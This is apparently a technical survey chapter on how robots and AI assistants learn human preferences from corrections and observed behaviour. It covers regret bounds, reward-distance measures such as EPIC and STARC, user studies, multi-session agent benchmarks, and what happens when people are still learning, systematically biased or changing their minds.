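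Let C be the total amount by which bad corrections mislead the learner. Cai, Gupta and colleagues prove a limit of order d + C, provided the learner knows in advance roughly how large C could be. Without that knowledge, a run of bad corrections can use up the limited movement available to the estimate and leave it stuck. Gupta and colleagues report a limit of order √d + C that doesn't require this knowledge, because revoked entries let the estimate move freely again. They describe how the proof changes but don't present the new version in full.

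People who follow the Boltzmann model make small errors all the time, so a more useful measure is D, the total amount by which the person's choices fall short of the best ones. Sakaue and colleagues showed that the assistant's regret against the person's actual choices is at most of order d log T + √(D d log T). *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, November 2026) improved this to √d + d^(1/4)√D by extending revocation. The assistant doesn't need to know D.

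The person with θ = (2, 1) and β = 3 loses about 0.05 on average each time they put away a blue bowl, so D grows steadily. If the household runs four times as long, D quadruples, but the part of the limit that depends on D only doubles. On average, the robot ends up doing about as well as the person. Measured against the best possible choices, the limit is of order √d + D, so it grows as fast as the person's errors. It covers systematic errors as well as random ones, but an error repeated every evening adds to D each time.

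The theorem also holds if the robot lacks a feature, but its guarantee is then weaker. If the robot's only features are colour and reach, the choices of the person who sorts dishes by grandmother look careless under any weights, and D keeps growing. The regret also counts only colour and reach, so it could be small even if dishes often end up with the wrong grandmother's set.

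## How are these methods tested on new preferences and new environments?

The limits on regret and mistakes hold only if the person and the reward fit the theorems' assumptions, so researchers also have to test the methods in experiments. A good score is evidence that a method works for new people or in new kitchens only if the test included them.

### What can be new in a test?

| New in the test | Example | What success shows | What stays open |
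|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with the same person | A second week with the same dishes | The robot keeps and uses what it learned | Whether it learned θ or a rule that happens to fit these dishes |
| Preferences from the training population | A household much like the others | The trained start suits a typical newcomer | How unusual people fare |
| Preferences outside that population | Someone who sorts by grandmother | Corrections can overrule the start | People who are further away still |
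| Environments or tasks | New dishes, or cooking instead of tidying | The learned θ is good enough to plan with there | Changes of another kind |
| Real people instead of simulated ones | Volunteers with their own tastes | The method copes with people who don't follow the choice model exactly | How close the estimate is to θ, which nobody knows |

Newman and colleagues trained and tested BLR-HAC separately in cupboards with 5, 10 and 25 dishes. This tests how well the method scales, because it has to learn 25 weights for 5 dishes and 625 weights for 25 dishes. It doesn't test transfer, which would require training the robot with one set of dishes and testing it with another. BLR-HAC would need changes before it could be tested this way, because its matrix has no row for a dish that was missing from the training data.

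Test people outside the training population also differ in how far their preferences are from those seen in training. A plot of each person's error against their distance from the nearest training preference is more informative than one average error for all new people.

### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Suppose every blue dish in the training kitchen is small and every white dish is large. The person sorts by colour, with blue at the bottom and white at the top. The robot starts with a weight of 0 for colour and 1 for size, so it puts small dishes at the bottom and large ones at the top. It never makes an error, so under the simple rule it never changes its weights. It would score perfectly on a thousand new evenings with these dishes, or in a thousand new households that sort by colour and own the same dishes.

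Then the household buys a new set with equal numbers of small blue, large blue, small white and large white dishes. The robot puts the small blue and large white dishes on the correct shelf and the other two kinds on the wrong one. Its accuracy is 50%, the same as choosing a shelf by coin flip.

This score assumes that the robot can no longer learn. If it can still learn and the step size is 1, it recovers after the first correction. The robot puts a large blue dish at the top, the person moves it to the bottom, and the weights become 1 for colour and 0 for size. A household would want results from both a test without corrections, which measures what the robot had learned before the dishes changed, and a test with corrections, which measures how quickly it recovers.

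### Accuracy, regret and corrections

Action accuracy is the share of the robot's choices that match the person's. It counts every error equally, whereas regret adds up how much reward the person loses from each error. If a robot puts six of twelve dishes on a shelf the person likes slightly less, losing 0.01 each time, its accuracy is 50% and its regret is 0.06. If another robot places eleven dishes correctly but leaves the twelfth, a crystal decanter, where it will fall, losing 5, its accuracy is 92% and its regret is 5.

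The number of corrections measures how much work the robot leaves to the person. In this example, the person would probably correct only the decanter. But the number also depends on the person's patience. Someone who has given up on the robot makes no corrections, so the log for that evening looks the same as if the robot had made no mistakes.

None of these measures shows directly whether the learned reward will work elsewhere. Researchers can test this by planning with the learned reward in a changed environment and scoring the resulting behaviour by the true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method and describe two ways it can mislead. A poor planner can make a correct reward look wrong. The method can also make a wrong reward look correct. For example, if a robot knows a person's favourite shelf but has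 the other two in the wrong order, the error won't show until the favourite is full.

### Measuring the distance to the true reward

Gleave and colleagues instead compare the learned reward with the true one directly. Subtracting one from the other won't do, because rescaling a reward or moving value to an earlier or later step, as with the cleared shelf and the plates, leaves the best policy unchanged:

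$$R'(s,a,s') = \lambda R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here λ is any positive number, $s'$ is the next state and Φ gives each state an arbitrary number. Adding the terms with Φ is known as potential shaping. The distance proposed by Gleave and colleagues, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes it:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

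The capital letters stand for random states and actions. If Φ(s) rises by 1, the first term falls by 1 and −R(s, A, S′) rises by 1, so the change cancels. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a coverage distribution, which is a mix of transitions that the researcher chooses. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2},$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

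The next table shows the result of applying EPIC to the robot that sorts by size, with learning switched off. A correct placement is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and the coverage distribution puts each dish on the two shelves equally often.

| Dishes in the test | Accuracy | Corrections per 12 dishes | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only small blue and large white | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with 10% large blue or small white | 90% | 1.2 | 0.32 |
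| All four kinds equally | 50% | 6 | 0.71 |
| Only large blue and small white | 0% | 12 | 1 |

EPIC misses the error in the first row, as accuracy does. But with EPIC, a researcher can include large blue dishes in the coverage distribution before anyone has bought one, because both reward functions can be evaluated on them.

Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how badly the robot can plan. If it plans perfectly with the learned reward, its total shortfall is at most

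$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D,$$

where R is the true reward and K grows if the best policies often use transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1 or −1 and the smallest possible K, which is 1, the limit is 160D. No two policies can differ by more than 20 in that case, so the limit is informative only for distances below 0.125.

### Planning with the reward in a changed maze

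To test whether the distance is predictive in practice, Gleave and colleagues used a simulated maze in which a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Several methods learned a reward from artificial data based on the true reward. The researchers then trained new policies on each learned reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also included a reward they designed, Mirage, which is higher than the true reward near one spot far from the goal and equal to it everywhere else. Returns closer to zero are better.

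| Reward | EPIC, random movements | EPIC, random and expert movements | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
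| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Adversarial IRL trains a reward and a policy together. In the original maze, two policies trained this way scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the two learned rewards did terribly in the same maze. Testing only the original policies would have missed this failure. An assistant that uses a learned reward in a new kitchen also has to plan from scratch, so it needs to pass this test.

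The distance for Mirage depends heavily on coverage. It is only 0.02 with random movements, which rarely reach the misleading spot, but 0.40 when an expert's movements are mixed in, because they take the point around the wall more often. The table also shows a problem with rollouts. In the changed maze, the policy trained on the reward learned from comparisons scored higher under the true reward than the policy trained on the true reward itself. This would be impossible with perfect planning, so the difference must come from the policy training.

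### A distance for a particular environment

*STARC* (Standardised Reward Comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances between rewards that take the environment into account. Suppose one reward gives 0.9 for the act of clearing a shelf and another gives 0.9 only if the shelf ends up clear. As long as clearing always works, the two are equivalent for planning and their STARC distance is 0. If a flatmate moves in and immediately refills every cleared shelf, the rewards are no longer equivalent, and a STARC distance computed for the new household is above 0. EPIC gives them a nonzero distance even before the flatmate moves in, provided its coverage distribution includes the case in which clearing fails.

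One version adjusts each reward by

$$c(R)(s,a) = E\big[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big],$$

where V is the value of each state under some fixed policy, such as choosing at random. It then scales both results to length 1 and measures how far apart they are. Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also limits the worst-case regret from above and from below, as a share of the range between the best and the worst policy. They show that EPIC gives neither limit for regret defined in this way.

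In 49,152 pairs of rewards on small random tasks, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for STARC and 0.778 for EPIC. Combining EPIC's adjustment with a different way of measuring length and distance lowered the correlation to 0.052. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, Skalse and colleagues could only estimate STARC from samples. On a scale from 0 to 2, they got 0.90 for two equivalent rewards and 1.71 for two opposite ones. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but 0.90 is very misleading as an absolute distance, because equivalent rewards should score 0.

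*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) rescales the distance between rewards to run from 0 to 1 and describes about 0.5 as the value for unrelated rewards. Almost all pairs of rewards are unrelated. (Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 would give 0.71 on this scale if the distance is ordinary straight-line distance.) A learned reward with a distance of 0.5 may therefore be no better than a random guess, though a reader might take the figure to mean that it is half right.

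Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, 2025) object that EPIC needs rewards for far more transitions than people usually record. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 possible transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can produce fewer than 400. If the other rewards are unknown, EPIC's averages become unreliable. They also point out that computing STARC's values can take about as much computation as the planning that reward distances were meant to avoid. Their alternative, SRRD, adds more averages to handle sparse data. This problem is smaller in a kitchen with a linear reward and known features, because anyone can calculate the reward of an arrangement that has never occurred.

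All these distances require the true reward, which is known for simulated people but not for real ones. For real people, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest cluster, since several methods produced similar results. That could fail in the kitchen with only small blue and large white dishes, where several methods might attribute the person's choices to size because they were all trained on the same population.

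### A week of exercise breaks

In *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) tested predictions of real people's behaviour. Their robot guides office workers through exercise breaks. A physiotherapist recommends certain exercises, but people are free to do others.

The method, observational repeated IRL, relaxes the model of Amin and colleagues. The robot only watches, so nobody has to correct it. It knows what each task is for, but not how much the person cares about it. In task $i$, the person's weights are

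$$\omega_i = \theta + k_iR_i,$$

where $R_i$ describes the physiotherapist's advice and the robot has to learn both θ and the number $k_i$. Suppose the advice is to exercise the neck, and the person exercises their back. If the robot knew that the advice was worth 1 to this person, it could conclude that they value back exercises at least 1 more than neck exercises. With $k_i$ unknown, they may like the back exercises only slightly more and hardly care about the advice. Other days help to separate the two explanations. A person who exercises the neck only when the physiotherapist recommends it must give the advice some weight.

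Woodworth and colleagues estimate the weights with a maximum-margin method, which looks for weights that make the person's behaviour clearly better than the alternatives:

$$\min_{\theta,K,\xi}\ \|\theta\|^2 + B\,\|K-d\|^2 + C\sum_i\xi_i$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \omega_i\cdot\mu(\pi_i^*) \ \ge\ \omega_i\cdot\mu(\pi) + m(\pi_i^*,\pi) - \xi_i \quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } \pi$$

Here $\pi_i^*$ is what the person did in task $i$, π is any alternative, and μ gives the feature expectations. The margin $m$ is larger for alternatives that differ more from what the person did. Without it, weights of zero would satisfy every constraint. The slack $\xi_i$ allows for imperfect choices, and C sets how heavily that slack is penalised. K is the list of all the $k_i$, and the term with B pulls them towards a positive constant d, on the assumption that people usually give the task some weight.

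The sum is quadratic and the constraints are linear, so standard software can solve the problem. There are far too many alternatives to list, so the algorithm adds constraints in stages as it finds alternatives that score too well.

If a new task involves advice the person has never received, no constraint contains that advice's $k_i$, and the formula's estimate is just d. The robot's prediction then depends partly on d, which the designer picked.

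Four people aged 20 to 24 took part in the study, with about two ten-minute sessions a day from Monday to Friday. At each session, a mobile robot with a touch screen showed one of six sets of advice and offered 16 exercises, one standing and one non-standing for each of eight parts of the body. Participants chose which exercises to do and for how long. The robot gave instructions but did not adapt its suggestions to what the algorithm had inferred.

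Woodworth and colleagues fitted the model to a participant's first n sessions and predicted how the participant would spend their time in the next one. The average squared error fell as n grew, though more slowly at larger n. The model also inferred that one participant preferred standing exercises and back exercises. These results are useful evidence that a model can learn to predict real people's behavior within a week by passively observing them.

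It is hard to judge how much the method helps because the study didn't compare it with another. An obvious baseline would predict that a person will do what they did on average in earlier sessions, and its error would normally also fall with more sessions. Some new sessions also reused earlier tasks. There were about ten sessions but only six sets of advice, so at least four sessions must have repeated earlier advice.

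Woodworth and colleagues also report that θ changed little after six iterations, which are steps of the computation rather than further days of observation. They compared θ with the algorithm's own final estimate, so the result shows that the algorithm settles quickly, but not whether it settles on the correct θ.

### Nine rounds with a clothes hanger

*Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation* (van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger, 2024) tested a robot that acted on its estimates of people's goals and preferences while they worked with it. At Delft University of Technology, a person and a robot arm together carried a clothes hanger between three supports. In each episode, the robot had to guess which support the person wanted to move the hanger to. Over several episodes, it learned which routes they preferred, such as whether they lowered the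 hanger before turning it.

After each episode, when the goal was clear, the robot updated its model of the person with one gradient step on the maximum entropy IRL likelihood. This model was separate from the robot's own reward, which was −1 for a move the person opposed and −0.33 for waiting when it could have helped. If later steps are ignored, the robot should therefore move only when it is at least 67% sure that the person doesn't oppose the move.

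Twenty-four people aged 19 to 77 each did nine episodes with this robot and nine with an imitator, a robot that repeated what the person had last done in the same state after starting from the same support. About half the participants began with each robot.

The imitator did better only in the third episode, the only one in which the person took the hanger to the same place as on the previous trip from that support. In most of the others, the learning robot made more correct moves, and it made no more wrong moves overall. A test made up of repeated trips would thus have favoured the imitator. Van der Spaa and colleagues also calculated what a plain IRL learner would have done with the recorded movements. The plain learner adapted less well to new goals than the robot with a separate model of the person.

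Participants found the task easier with the learning robot (p = 0.006) and felt that it supported their goal (p = 0.007) and understood their preferences better (p = 0.035). They did not rate it as learning significantly faster. They also did not push less, as the measured forces were generally higher whenever a robot was more active, whether or not it was right. None of the twelve questionnaire comparisons would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, so the counts of correct moves are better evidence.

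Unlike most studies, this one used real people who chose their own preferences. However, those preferences were stationary because the researchers asked participants to state one beforehand and keep to it whatever the robot did. When people turned back halfway in the eighth episode, the update treated the whole trip as heading for its final goal, and the robot's estimate of a preference it had already learned became less certain.

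Van der Spaa and colleagues tested new environments by simulating a person and a robot carrying a wheel between a rack and two stands, whose positions changed before every episode. When the simulated person acted consistently, the robot settled on a good policy within four to eight episodes. Learning transfers between layouts mostly because the features measure positions relative to the stands, so a weight learned in one layout also applies in the next. One preference involved a detour that the features could not fully express, and in that case the robot remained uncertain about one of the moves.

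### Language-model assistants over several sessions

Most of the new benchmarks for repeated assistance test agents built on large language models, often with another model simulating the user. In *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), each simulated user has a set of preferences, and an agent works with the same user over several sessions. Agents with a memory for those preferences completed more tasks and required less effort from the user. In a study with human users, memory also improved their experience.

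*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same benchmark for mathematics and programming, where a solution must be correct and suit the user's style. Each method is tested in 3,600 sessions, 60 with each of 60 simulated users, so the test covers only 60 sets of preferences. The aggregate scores pool all the sessions, so an agent that starts well can get the same score as one that learns quickly.

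Of these benchmarks, the one in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) is closest to the test with the new dishes. An agent sees a user's earlier requests to various software tools and has to apply an unstated preference to a setting it has not filled in for that user before. For example, someone who has always chosen cheap flights and cheap restaurants might now ask for a hotel. Such cases make up 29.3% of the benchmark and should be scored separately, because an agent could do well on the other 70.7% and still be bad at transfer.

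New tasks can also be close to old ones. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) aims to recover the information an agent has about its user by watching the agent, then tests the recovered description on three other requests for the same user. The benchmark has 16,323 cases from four datasets, but the new requests depend on the same information as the original. In one dataset, which has 5,000 interactions from only 79 users, they also stay in the same domain where possible.

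*PERMA* (2026) follows ten user profiles across several domains and includes preferences that change, so a learner that assumes a fixed θ should struggle with parts of it. *APeB* (2026) tests whether an agent can infer a shopper's preferences from their history and choose among similar products. Accuracy can be a harsh measure there, because the second-best product may suit the shopper almost as well. *AdaptArena* (September 2026) still described inferring unstated preferences from past behaviour and applying them during a new task as a key open challenge for web agents.

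A language model that simulates a user usually works from a written description of that user's preferences. An agent that learns these preferences has shown that it can learn what another model could put into words. It may do less well with people who can't explain their preferences, such as someone who moves a cup without knowing why.

### A test protocol

A test of a household robot should first split the data by person, with all of one person's evenings in either training or testing. Otherwise, the robot's initial estimate already reflects the test person's habits. Researchers should also choose the features, the step size and β without using the test people's data, because they often adjust these until the results look good. They should then split the dishes too, choosing test dishes in which features that always occurred together in training appear separately. The two splits give four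 combinations of training or test people with training or test dishes.

| | Dishes from training | New dishes |
|---|---|---|
| People from training | Has the robot remembered their habits? | Did it learn why they had them? |
| New people | Does the trained start help a newcomer? | Is the robot useful in an unfamiliar household? |

For each new person, researchers should run the robot for perhaps 20 evenings and plot its errors for each evening. One robot might make two errors every evening, while another might make 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 errors on the first five evenings and none afterwards. Both average two errors an evening, but after a year the second household would be much happier. On some evenings, the researchers should also copy the robot, switch off learning in the copy, and have it put away the new dishes to see whether progress with the familiar dishes carries over.

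The main test compares a learner that has a trained start with the same learner starting from nothing. If the trained start gives no advantage after the third evening, its benefit is limited to the first three. Adding a robot that uses the trained start but never updates it, and one that copies what the person did last time, would make the result easier to interpret. In a study with real people, each person should try every robot, in an order that varies between people, as in the Delft study.

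The results should show how much people differ. Suppose the robot needs on average two fewer corrections an evening than the learner that starts from nothing, and this saving has a standard deviation of two between people. The standard error of the average saving is then at least 1 with four people and at least 0.2 with a hundred, however many evenings each person contributes.

With real people, researchers also need to know how predictable each person is. They can ask everyone to put the same dishes away twice, a week apart, without the robot. Suppose someone choosing between two shelves puts 85% of the dishes on the same shelf both times. If they are equally consistent with every dish, they make their usual choice about 92% of the time, and no robot can predict their choices more accurately than that.

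## What goes wrong when the assumptions about the person are false?

A person who puts some dishes on a different shelf a week later may just be careless, which the Boltzmann choice model allows for. They may also have found the first shelf inconvenient, be sorting by something the robot can't see, or have changed their mind. The model treats all of these as mistakes, although each needs a different response.

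### The person is still finding out

The assistive multi-armed bandit by Chan and colleagues is the earlier model of a newcomer who learns what they like from random payoffs that the robot can't see. When the robot helps, the person asks for an option in each round, the robot grants the request or picks another option, and the person experiences the result.

If the person already knows what the options are worth, the robot can help them simply by always picking the option they have requested most often. Suppose two options are worth 0.7 and 0.5 on average, and the person asks for the better one 80% of the time. The robot's expected total loss is then at most 1, however long they continue, by a formula that Chan and colleagues prove.

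The same rule can fail badly with someone who is still learning, because one bad experience can affect every later request, whereas a careless person's slips average out over time. Suppose a newcomer's flat has a hook for mugs. They know from experience that the shelf works well on half of all mornings. The hook would work well on 70%, but they have never used one. They try it once, and after that they ask for whichever place has the better average so far. There is a 30% chance that the first morning goes badly, which leaves the hook with an average of 0, and the newcomer never asks for it again. The shelf soon becomes the most frequent request, so the robot never uses the hook either, and the newcomer permanently loses an average of 0.2 a morning.

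In Chan and colleagues' solution, the robot tries each option occasionally, at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise follows the most frequent request. Each time the robot hangs the mug on the hook, the newcomer learns more about that option, until they start asking for it themselves. The average loss goes to zero for anyone who most often asks for the option with the best average so far. But the robot has to override some requests on purpose, so the earlier concerns about testing people without their agreement also apply.

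A person who learns badly can be easy to help. Someone who follows "win-stay, lose-shift" asks for the same place after a good morning and a different one after a bad morning. Alone, they would use the hook on only 62.5% of mornings, even after years. But the robot can infer from each request exactly how the previous morning went, so it can learn as fast as if it had seen the payoffs itself. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, this person and a robot together lost 3.5 on average, close to the 3.2 that the best learner lost alone.

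The next table shows how much total reward the robot added in these simulations.

| How the person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling (picks an option as often as it seems likely to be best) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit (favours options that could still turn out well) | +2.43 | +1.28 |
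| Gittins index (close to the best possible learning) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A robot that ignored the person's learning left four of the five kinds of learner worse off than having no robot. Even with the right model, the robot left the Gittins learner slightly worse off, because training found only an approximately optimal policy. A robot trained to help the first kind of learner helped the first four kinds, so a rough model of learning may be enough. However, a robot trained to help the Gittins learner left four of the five worse off. All the people in these tests were simulated, so the results don't show how real newcomers learn about their kitchens.

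### Learning can reveal more than habit

In a kitchen, the robot often sees both the person's request and the result of that choice. It can then work out how pleased the person would have been with the result under each possible θ. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, use this to infer preferences from changes in behaviour.

In their example, one action usually produces an apple and another usually produces a banana, but each sometimes produces the other fruit. Suppose the person values the fruit they like at 1 and the other at −1, and β is 3. If mix-ups happen 10% of the time, someone who knows this nearly always picks the right action, and each such choice is 121 to 1 evidence for their preference. If mix-ups happen 40% of the time, the action has less effect on which fruit they get, so the choice is only 3.3 to 1 evidence, and at 50%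 it is no evidence.

A newcomer might judge an action by what it last produced, after making their first choice at random. If they get a banana and then repeat the action, the odds are 20 to 1 that they like bananas, whatever the rate of mix-ups. Two choices by the experienced person give odds of only 11 to 1 when the mix-up rate is 40%, but they reveal far more than the newcomer's choices when mix-ups are rare.

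The method simulates a learner for every candidate θ. After each run, it calculates the reward that learner would have received, updates the learner's estimates, and uses them to predict what the person will do next. A candidate gains probability when its learner predicts well. Giles and Chan tested this with four reward functions that lead to the same behaviour once a person has finished learning. The robot identified the right one by watching a learner with β = 5, but could not tell them apart by watching an experienced agent. The ambiguity can therefore remain after repeated observation if the robot never sees the person's early attempts.

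This only works if the robot knows that the person is learning. In a 5 × 5 grid, the robot started by giving each of 25 candidate rewards a probability of 4%. When it mistook a learner for an expert, or an expert for a learner, the true reward's probability was barely above 4% after 181 runs. A robot that expected some learning usually did well, even with the wrong parameters for it. The earliest runs gave the worst inferences, which Giles and Chan think justifies letting people practise before anyone records their demonstrations. A household robot could similarly give little weight to a newcomer's first few weeks.

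*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a robot can infer without knowing the person's learning rule. It first assumes only that the person's average regret goes to zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a robot that copies the person's last choice then loses at most 1 more in total than the person does. But the robot can't learn the weights. Someone who has always used the bottom shelf might care about nothing else or might like all the shelves equally, and would have zero regret either way. Copying doesn't help the robot choose another shelf when the bottom one is full.

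Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result by assuming that the person follows the Boltzmann formula with their own estimates of the rewards. They prove that the robot's average error goes to zero if the person's estimates improve quickly enough and no option becomes too rare. The robot counts how often the person picks each option and takes logarithms to estimate the rewards. Suppose the bottom shelf is worth 2 and the top shelf 0, and β is 1. The person will eventually use the bottom shelf 7.4 times as often as the top, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, the true difference. If the person spends the first week putting everything on the top shelf, the typical estimate of the difference is 1.51 after 100 evenings and 1.94 after 1,000. Leaving out the first week would correct the estimate much sooner, but the robot would have to know when the person had stopped learning. The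 robot must also know β, and the proof doesn't cover options with random payoffs, such as the hook.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Some errors don't go away with experience. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. A short-sighted planner ignores rewards more than a few steps away, for example, and an optimist exaggerates the chance of good outcomes. In their formula, an optimist replaces the probability $P(s')$ of each next state with one proportional to

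$$P(s')\,\exp\big(\omega\,[r+\gamma V(s')]\big),$$

where ω measures the optimism. If two outcomes worth 2 and 0 are equally likely, an optimist with ω = 1 acts as if the better one had a probability of 88%.

A person's planning errors can reveal preferences that perfect planning would not. Suppose the best place for a mug is a cupboard across the room, worth 4, and a hook beside the dishwasher is worth 1 to some people and 0 to others. Anyone who plans ahead walks to the cupboard either way, so the robot learns nothing about the hook. A short-sighted person uses the hook only if it is worth something to them, so a robot that knows they are short-sighted can learn whether they value it.

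In simulations of 20 random tasks with 64 candidate rewards, seven of the eight kinds of error led to better inference than perfect planning, provided that the error had a suitable strength and the robot knew exactly what it was. Optimism helped the most. The exception was prospect bias, in which people become less sensitive to gains and losses as they get larger, and may weigh losses more heavily than gains. In a driving simulation with four candidate rewards, the robot typically gave the true one a probability of 50% if the driver planned three steps ahead, 44% for five steps and 25% for seven, which means it learned nothing from the seven-step driver. That driver merged in much the same way under all four rewards, whereas the other drivers sometimes left the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed.

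The benefit disappears if the robot has the wrong model. Suppose it assumes Boltzmann errors with β = 1 and is choosing between the true weights (4 for the cupboard and 1 for the hook) and the reverse. Each time the short-sighted person uses the hook, the odds in favor of the reversed weights grow by a factor of 20. After two evenings they are 400 to 1, and the robot would have done better not to watch. In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan also found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann errors could leave the robot worse off than keeping its prior. This mistake mattered much more than which bias the person had.

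The robot's model of the person's errors doesn't have to be exact. In many of the tests, a robot that knew the kind of error but not its strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann errors, and so did a robot that confused two kinds of short-sightedness. But the robot first has to find out that the person is short-sighted, and someone who keeps using the hook may just like it. The robot can learn more when the person is already standing next to the cupboard with a mug. If they go back to the hook, they probably prefer it. If they use the cupboard, they probably chose the hook before to save themselves a walk.

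The researchers used simulations because real people combine several biases and nobody knows their true reward. The researchers also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. A household would probably find it easier to answer the robot's questions than to learn this.

### A feature is missing

None of these models of the person helps if the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. Someone who sorts dishes by which grandmother they came from will look careless to a robot whose only features are the dishes' colour and how easy they are to reach. But the person's corrections can show that a feature is missing.

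Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a test for this that Andreea Bobu and others introduced in 2018. When someone pushes a robot arm, the robot calculates the smallest push that would have changed its features by the same amount. If the real push was much harder, the person was probably trying to change something else. The robot's confidence that it understands the push is

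$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\big(\|u_H\|^2-\|u_H^*\|^2\big)},$$

where $u_H$ is the actual push, $u_H^*$ is the smallest equivalent one, λ is the cost of effort and $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push.

Suppose a seven-jointed arm represents only the height and tilt of a cup, and λ is 1. The person pushes the arm down with a force of 5. The smallest push with the same effect on height would have been 4.8, so the confidence is 7 / (2 × 1.96), or about 1.8. Then the person pushes the arm sideways with the same force, away from a laptop. The cup also drops slightly, but a push of 0.5 would have been enough to lower it that much, so the confidence is only 0.14. With an ordinary update, the robot would infer that the person wants the cup a little lower. The 2018 method makes a much smaller update because the confidence is low. In follow-up work in 2021, the robot asked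 the person to teach it the missing feature.

Lourenço and colleagues point out that the robot may already have the right feature in the wrong place. It may have learned to avoid an area of the table because the laptop was there during training, without knowing that the laptop was the reason. If the laptop moves and the person pushes the arm away from it, the robot would learn a second laptop feature, and after several moves its list would be full of duplicates. The new method first checks whether an old feature could explain the push:

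1. The robot notes which object has moved and by how much.
2. It shifts its own path and the corrected path back by the same distance, as if the object were still in its old position.
3. It calculates, for each feature, how well that feature would explain the push there.
4. If a feature explains it well, the robot attaches that feature to the object. If none does, it asks the person for demonstrations of a new one.

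In a simulation with a laptop and a vase, the laptop feature totalled 20.13 along the robot's shifted path and 18.6 along the corrected one, while the vase feature was 0 along both. The robot correctly moved the laptop feature to the laptop's new position. The paper demonstrates the method on one simulated arm, with corrections given by a cursor, and doesn't compare it with other methods or test it with users. The method also assumes that each push concerns a single feature, and someone has to set the confidence level below which the robot asks for help.

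Low confidence may also mean that the choice model is wrong or that the person slipped. Lourenço and colleagues do not distinguish a wrong choice model from missing features, and leave this to future work. With dishes, repetition would help rule out slips. Suppose two blue bowls look identical to the robot, but every evening the person puts one on the bottom shelf and the other on the top. A careless person would mix them up, so if the person returns each bowl to its own shelf for two weeks, the robot is almost certainly missing a feature. It can then hold up both bowls and ask what the difference is.

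### Preferences that change

So far θ has stayed the same, but it can change through a switch, a drift or an influence. A switch is sudden, such as when a person hurts their back and starts to care much more about reach. BLR-HAC's test with a new random preference after episode 10 was a switch. A drift is gradual, like a slowly growing dislike of clutter. An influence is a change that the assistant causes. If the robot always hangs the mugs on the hook, the person may come to like them there.

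For a switch or a drift, the simplest repair is to stop shrinking the step size. Suppose the robot gets a noisy reading of one weight each evening, with a random error of standard deviation 1, and moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reading. (A real correction is less direct evidence, but the trade-off is similar.)

| Step size α | Typical random error | Evenings to halve the error after a switch | Lag behind a drift of 0.01 an evening |
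|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 7 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 35 | 0.49 |
| Shrinking (average of all readings), after 100 evenings | 0.10 | 100 | 0.50 and growing |

With a constant step size α, the random error levels off at $\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$, however long the preference stays fixed. In return, the robot recovers from a switch as quickly in its tenth year as in its first. Regret guarantees that tolerate some bad corrections are of limited use after a lasting switch, because the corrections can contradict the old θ indefinitely.

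*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated form of the cooperative game between a human and a robot, in which the person's preference θ can change every round. In each round, the person sees the current θ and acts, and the assistant responds without seeing θ. Both then observe the reward, which an IRL learner never sees.

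Their assistant learns how to respond to what the person does, rather than estimating a lasting θ. For example, it might learn that a cup left by the sink means "clear everything away" and a cup left on the table means "I'm still working here". The person's wishes can then differ every evening, as long as the signals keep their meaning.

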